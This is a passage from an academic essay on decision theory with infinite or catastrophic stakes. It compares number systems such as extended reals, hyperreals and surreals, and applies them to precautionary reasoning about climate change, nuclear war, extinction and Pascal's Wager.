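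A plausibility test also can't decide between two plausible dangers. Suppose emissions cuts would lower the chance of catastrophic warming from 10% to 8% and raise the chance of nuclear war from 10% to 11%. Both risks pass the test, so we still have to compare them. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, reach a similar conclusion about real policy. They argue that a precautionary principle lets us avoid difficult judgements about risk only if the precautions cost little. Measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks themselves. For example, an unpopular policy could bring to power a government that does nothing about the climate.

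If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the cuts lower the total chance of catastrophe from 20% to 19%. Their benefit is 0.02ω − 0.01ω = 0.01ω, which stays positive if we replace ω with a finite S or a growing S(N). Stochastic dominance also favours the cuts, without using any number for severity. If nuclear war were more than twice as bad as the warming, the cuts would do more harm than good.

In the extended reals, the total expected loss is ∞ with or without the cuts. Rendall concludes that a literally infinite loss would offer no practical guidance, and that precautionary reasoning works because the loss from extinction is enormous but finite. His conclusion is right for the extended reals but too strong for infinite losses in general, because probabilities still matter when the loss is ω.

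Jackson and Rogers (2019) argue in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager* that the many-gods objection and Hájek's argument from mixed strategies are formal rather than substantive problems, and that both fail for the same reason. The catastrophe cases support treating the two together. In the extended reals, a 54% chance of catastrophe ties with an 8% chance, and a 20% chance ties with a 19% chance. A number system in which half of an infinite loss is less than the whole breaks both ties.

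Manson's argument still defeats any principle that ignores probabilities. Chen and Rubio similarly conclude that the Wager is mathematically coherent, but that what someone should do depends on how likely they think each god is. Someone who regards extinction as infinitely bad must also compare the risk of extinction from acting with the risk from not acting. Rendall reports Nordhaus's warning that infinite losses could make it rational to fight preventive wars over barely detectable shifts of power in the distant future. With hyperreal severities, such a war would be justified only if it lowered the overall chance of extinction. A war that removed a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction but added a one-in-a-thousand risk of nuclear extinction would be infinitely bad.

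If a precaution raises one risk by exactly as much as it lowers an equally severe one, the infinite terms cancel and only the finite gains and losses remain. This is the result Leben wanted in his AI wager, but it requires equal chances and equal severities, and he assumed only that both dangers were plausible.

We can't determine whether a precaution is worthwhile just by choosing an infinite number system. If the system takes probabilities into account, the answer depends on estimates of both risks and on how bad each catastrophe would be.

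### When survival could be infinitely good or infinitely bad

So far, every infinite outcome has been a loss. Now suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival leads either to an endless good future worth ω or to an endless bad one. As in the base case, A raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91% and B raises it to 92%. Neither action affects which kind of future follows:

| Chance of a good future, given survival | Value of a bad future | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
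|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −ω | 0.002ω | 0.004ω |
| 50% | −ω | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −ω | −0.002ω | −0.004ω |
| 60% | −2ω | −0.002ω | −0.004ω |

As in Wilkinson's model, B is better than A only if survival is good on average. To rank the actions, we therefore need to know how likely and how extreme the good and bad futures are.

In the extended reals, none of these options has a value, because each could result in either ∞ or −∞. Chen and Rubio note that cardinal and ordinal numbers don't help, since subtracting an infinite number from itself is undefined in those systems too. The surreal numbers give the same values as the table.

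Baker describes the same difficulty for people who are unsure which moral theory is true and weigh each theory by its probability. If they think every action has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, then the expected value of every action is undefined and the method gives no advice.

One proposed solution is to choose the action with the largest p(∞) − p(−∞), where p is the probability of each outcome. In the first row of the table, this difference is 0.180 for doing nothing, 0.182 for A and 0.184 for B, which gives the same ranking as the surreal numbers. But the rule treats infinite gains and losses as equally large, so it still ranks B first in the last row, where the bad future is twice as extreme and B is the worst of the three.

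Baker raises a different objection. The rule ranks a guaranteed finite good of astronomical size below an option with a tiny chance of ∞, an even tinier chance of −∞, and near certainty of enormous but finite suffering. Surreal numbers give the same ranking if the two tiny chances are ordinary real numbers and the infinite outcomes are equally large. Anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to reject infinite stakes altogether, or at least to deny that they always take priority over finite ones.

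Relative utilities can rank the actions in the table if we use the endless bad future as the baseline, scoring it 0 and the good future 1. Extinction falls between them, and its score is the chance of the good future at which a gamble between the two futures would be as good as extinction. If that chance is 50%, extinction scores 0.5, and survival is better than extinction whenever the chance of a good future is above 50%. Someone who dreads the bad future more might choose 2/3, which matches the last row. A 60% chance of a good future would then be too low to make survival better than extinction.

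A lexical ranking requires the same judgement, recorded as scores for the three outcomes. Taking limits requires a rule for how quickly to count the good and bad futures, as Wilkinson's cut-offs showed. Using finite severities avoids undefined values but still requires the odds of each future and the ratio of the gain to the loss.

The odds of a good future can also matter more than the chance of survival. In the first row, a third action that left extinction risk at 10% but raised the chance of a good future from 60% to 61% would be worth 0.90 × 0.02ω = 0.018ω, or 4.5 times as much as B.
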